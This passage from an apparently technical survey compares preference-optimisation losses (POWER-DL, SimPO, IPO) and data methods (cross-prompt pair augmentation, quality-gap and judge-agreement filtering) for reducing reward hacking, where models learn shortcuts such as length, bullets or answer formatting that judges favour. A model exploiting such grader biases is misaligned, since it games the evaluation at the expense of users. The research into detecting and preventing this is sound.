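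−log σ( β[a(y_c) − a(y_r) + 1/|y_c| − 1/|y_r|] ) − ηβ · a(y_c)

The last term, weighted by η, raises the probability of chosen responses. In the example, the density answer is chosen in many pairs and the refusal in only one, so this term favours the density answer. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER's policy comes close to the best policy that the data cover, and that the gap shrinks as the dataset grows. But POWER alone still fails on their Type II example.

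Dynamic labels are meant to address Type II reward hacking. Each label starts at its recorded value and moves during training towards the value at which the policy would have no reason to change. If a comparison is rare, its label reaches that value before the policy has moved far, so the policy keeps its original preference. If a comparison is common, the policy learns from the label before it reaches that value.

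The proof assumes that the same few responses are compared with each other repeatedly. In a real dataset, nearly every response appears only once, so "rare" has to mean an unusual kind of response. How well the method detects such responses depends on how the network generalises.

Four experiments tested POWER with dynamic labels (POWER-DL) on Llama 3 8B. Two used existing responses and a model with only basic fine-tuning. The other two used the finished chat model's own responses, which a reward model ranked. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

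| Method | HelpSteer2, existing | HelpSteer2, own | UltraFeedback, existing | UltraFeedback, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| cDPO | 19.1% | 42.3% | 21.1% | 45.0% |
| IPO | 20.1% | 43.0% | 10.6% | 36.6% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
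| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL did best in all four settings, although χPO beat it on Arena-Hard in one setting (35.8% against 34.8%). It also maintained or improved mathematics scores, which SimPO sometimes lowered sharply.

The other rows are more useful for testing explanations of the problem. If unlimited margins were the main cause, cDPO and IPO should both have helped consistently, but cDPO stayed within 1.5 points of DPO and IPO was far worse on UltraFeedback. The likelihood term helped in only one setting, which fits the evidence that a fall in the chosen response's probability is often harmless. χPO matched DPO on the models' own responses but did much worse on existing ones. This may be because its theoretical guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the data, but the starting models also differed.

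POWER-DL's success is harder to interpret because it combines several changes. Adding dynamic labels to POWER raised scores by 2.0 to 3.6 points in every setting, the most consistent effect in the table. But chat benchmarks can't show whether the gain came from protecting rare, good responses. A direct test would reverse the labels on one rare kind of response and count how often the trained policy writes it.

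### A controlled comparison of 20 losses

Newer evidence makes large gains from changing the loss alone look less likely. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, on pairs of the model's own answers to GSM8K problems. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO, which scored 49.8%. The top two, ORPO (53.9%) and DPOP (53.6%), both also train the model to keep chosen responses likely. IPO scored 52.4%, and SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, at 38.2%.

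Li concludes that the choice of loss matters little, but the test could easily have missed useful gains. DPO's score varied by about 2.3 points between runs, and the correction for 19 comparisons was so strict that a lead of 4.1 points didn't count as significant. Each variant also used its published default settings rather than tuned ones.

The ranking changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO (83.9%) and IPO (81.4%). Li attributes much of SimPO's rise to formatting. Its score was 4.9 points lower when the grader accepted answers in any format, so part of the gain came from a style that the benchmark rewarded. The experiment covers only mathematics, so it provides little evidence on whether any of these losses prevents a model from learning a shortcut in chat data.

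### Pairing responses across prompts

If shortcuts cause reward hacking, changing the data is a more direct remedy than changing the loss. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) train an explicit reward model on data with added pairs in which style cannot predict the label. The reward model then labels responses for DPO.

For each prompt, the method combines the original chosen and rejected responses with those from two other randomly drawn prompts. The six responses form 15 pairs, and three rules set the labels.

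- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands. This covers one pair.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, it wins. This covers eight pairs.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the result is a tie. This covers six pairs.

One new pair might match the plain bubble answer with a bulleted answer about packing a suitcase. The bubble answer wins because it at least addresses ice. Across the eight pairs of this type, bullets are equally common among winners and losers, since each group contains as many originally chosen responses as rejected ones. If bullets appear in 70% of originally chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones, picking the bulleted response is right in 70% of the original pairs but only about 52% of all nine pairs with a winner.

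Liu and colleagues trained two reward models based on Gemma 2 9B, one on 700,000 ordinary pairs and one on those plus augmented pairs. They kept only the augmented pairs that the first model performed badly on, for a total of 2.4 million pairs. They then used Gemma to generate five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and trained it with DPO on the best and worst. The table also includes ODIN, a reward model that separates quality only from length.

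| Source of DPO labels | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

The policy's own answers improved, which supports the shortcut diagnosis. However, ODIN achieved about three-quarters of the gain in length-controlled win rate by addressing length alone. RRM's higher raw win rate suggests it removed other biases or preserved more quality.

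The ties should do the most to discourage shortcuts, because when both responses are off topic, any preference for bullets increases the loss. Yet leaving the ties out lowered the length-controlled win rate by less than a point. The reward model could also learn to favour bullets only when both responses are on topic. The augmented pairs would not fully rule that out, even though Liu and colleagues give a proof that these pairs remove the causal influence of style.

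In one test, the same opening phrase was added to 10% of chosen responses as a planted shortcut. When picking the best of several answers, the augmented reward model favoured that phrase less than the ordinary reward model did. The test didn't include DPO. Augmentation lowered the reward model's accuracy on reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%, but raised its average accuracy over four categories from 80.6% to 84.2%.

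Adding the new pairs directly to a DPO dataset might work less well. A policy almost never answers a question about ice with packing advice, so making that even less likely would increase the margin without changing what users see.

### Keeping pairs with a large difference in quality

Many developers filter their data by judge score. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and selecting pairs with large score differences. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical justification. A single label marks one response as the certain winner even if judges would prefer it only 55% of the time. This error is smaller when the true preference is strong.

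Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on human-labelled dialogue. Using all the data gave a win rate of 66.8%, while using only the 60% of pairs with the largest differences gave 73.6%. Random subsets reached at most 62.2%. The 60% cut-off was the best of several, so the true gain may be smaller. With explicit reward models, filtering out too many pairs made the final policy worse, and they suspect that the reward model learned an oversimplified preference from the remaining pairs.

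For DPO, their measure of difference was the implicit reward gap of a model already trained on the data. This gap can reflect a shortcut, and the filter would then keep the pairs where the shortcut is strongest. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the same kind of gap to select difficult pairs and trains on only 10% of the data. Combining the two approaches may be more useful than either alone, by selecting pairs with a large difference in quality, according to an outside judge, but a small difference in style.

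In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) used iterative DPO and varied the minimum rating difference between the two answers in a pair. GPT-4o rated answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and one of its own, from 0 to 6. Raising the minimum from 1 point to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. These are single runs on a 2024 model, with no unfiltered run for comparison. They suggest that most pairs were redundant, but not that filtering prevented hacking.

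The right threshold also depends on the dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the weight of pairs whose gap exceeds a threshold. On one dataset, setting the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of gaps sharply degraded the model, which began to repeat itself. On another, lowering it to the 95th percentile made the results worse.

### Keeping examples on which judges agree

Keeping only the pairs on which several judges agree removes random errors but can concentrate a bias the judges share. In the earlier example, a judge picks the longer answer in 70% of near-ties, which make up half of the data, so the longer answer wins 60% of all pairs. If three such judges vote independently and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, 37% of the near-ties remain, and the longer answer wins 93% of those. Across all the remaining pairs, the longer answer wins about 62% of the time, compared with 60% before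 filtering.

Yao and colleagues used a stricter filter. Three copies of Qwen3 8B scored each response for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and they kept a response only if all three scores were high or all three were low. A fourth copy subtracted small penalties for flaws. Two outside judges, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, preferred the KTO model trained on the filtered data to one trained with SimPO on ordinary data, by about 50% to 27% with the rest ties, so the improvement wasn't limited to the Qwen judges' own preferences.

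The gains were smaller with DPO. Training on 742 filtered pairs gave a score of 7.35 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, compared with 7.08 for 10,000 ordinary pairs. Both were below the model's score of 7.41 before training, so filtering only reduced the damage. On Llama 3.1 8B, even the filtered KTO model scored slightly lower than the starting model.

### What filtering throws away

Filtering may have removed useful training signal for mathematics. Yao and colleagues' KTO model's score fell from 6.45 to 5.70 on the mathematics part of MT-Bench. They suspect that the conciseness judge rejected long derivations and that few mathematics problems survived the filter. Ordinary DPO scored even lower, at 4.70, so filtering was probably not the only cause.

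Filters that require a large difference also remove close comparisons, such as two good explanations, one of which contains a subtle mistake. In the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, the average rating of the rejected responses fell from 3.7 to 0.9 as the filter became stricter. A capable policy rarely writes answers that bad, so learning to avoid them may change little. Judges make most of their errors on close pairs, so having a more careful judge relabel those pairs might work better than deleting them all.

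Discarding pairs according to which model wrote the winning answer can also lower the win rate. When Tsai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which GPT-4o's answer beat Llama's, the length-controlled win rate was 38.0%, compared with 43.9% for the full method. The rule removed every pair in which one of Llama's answers won, and these pairs became more common as Llama improved. It also made GPT-4o the author of every chosen response, which brings back the leak that judging individual texts should reduce.
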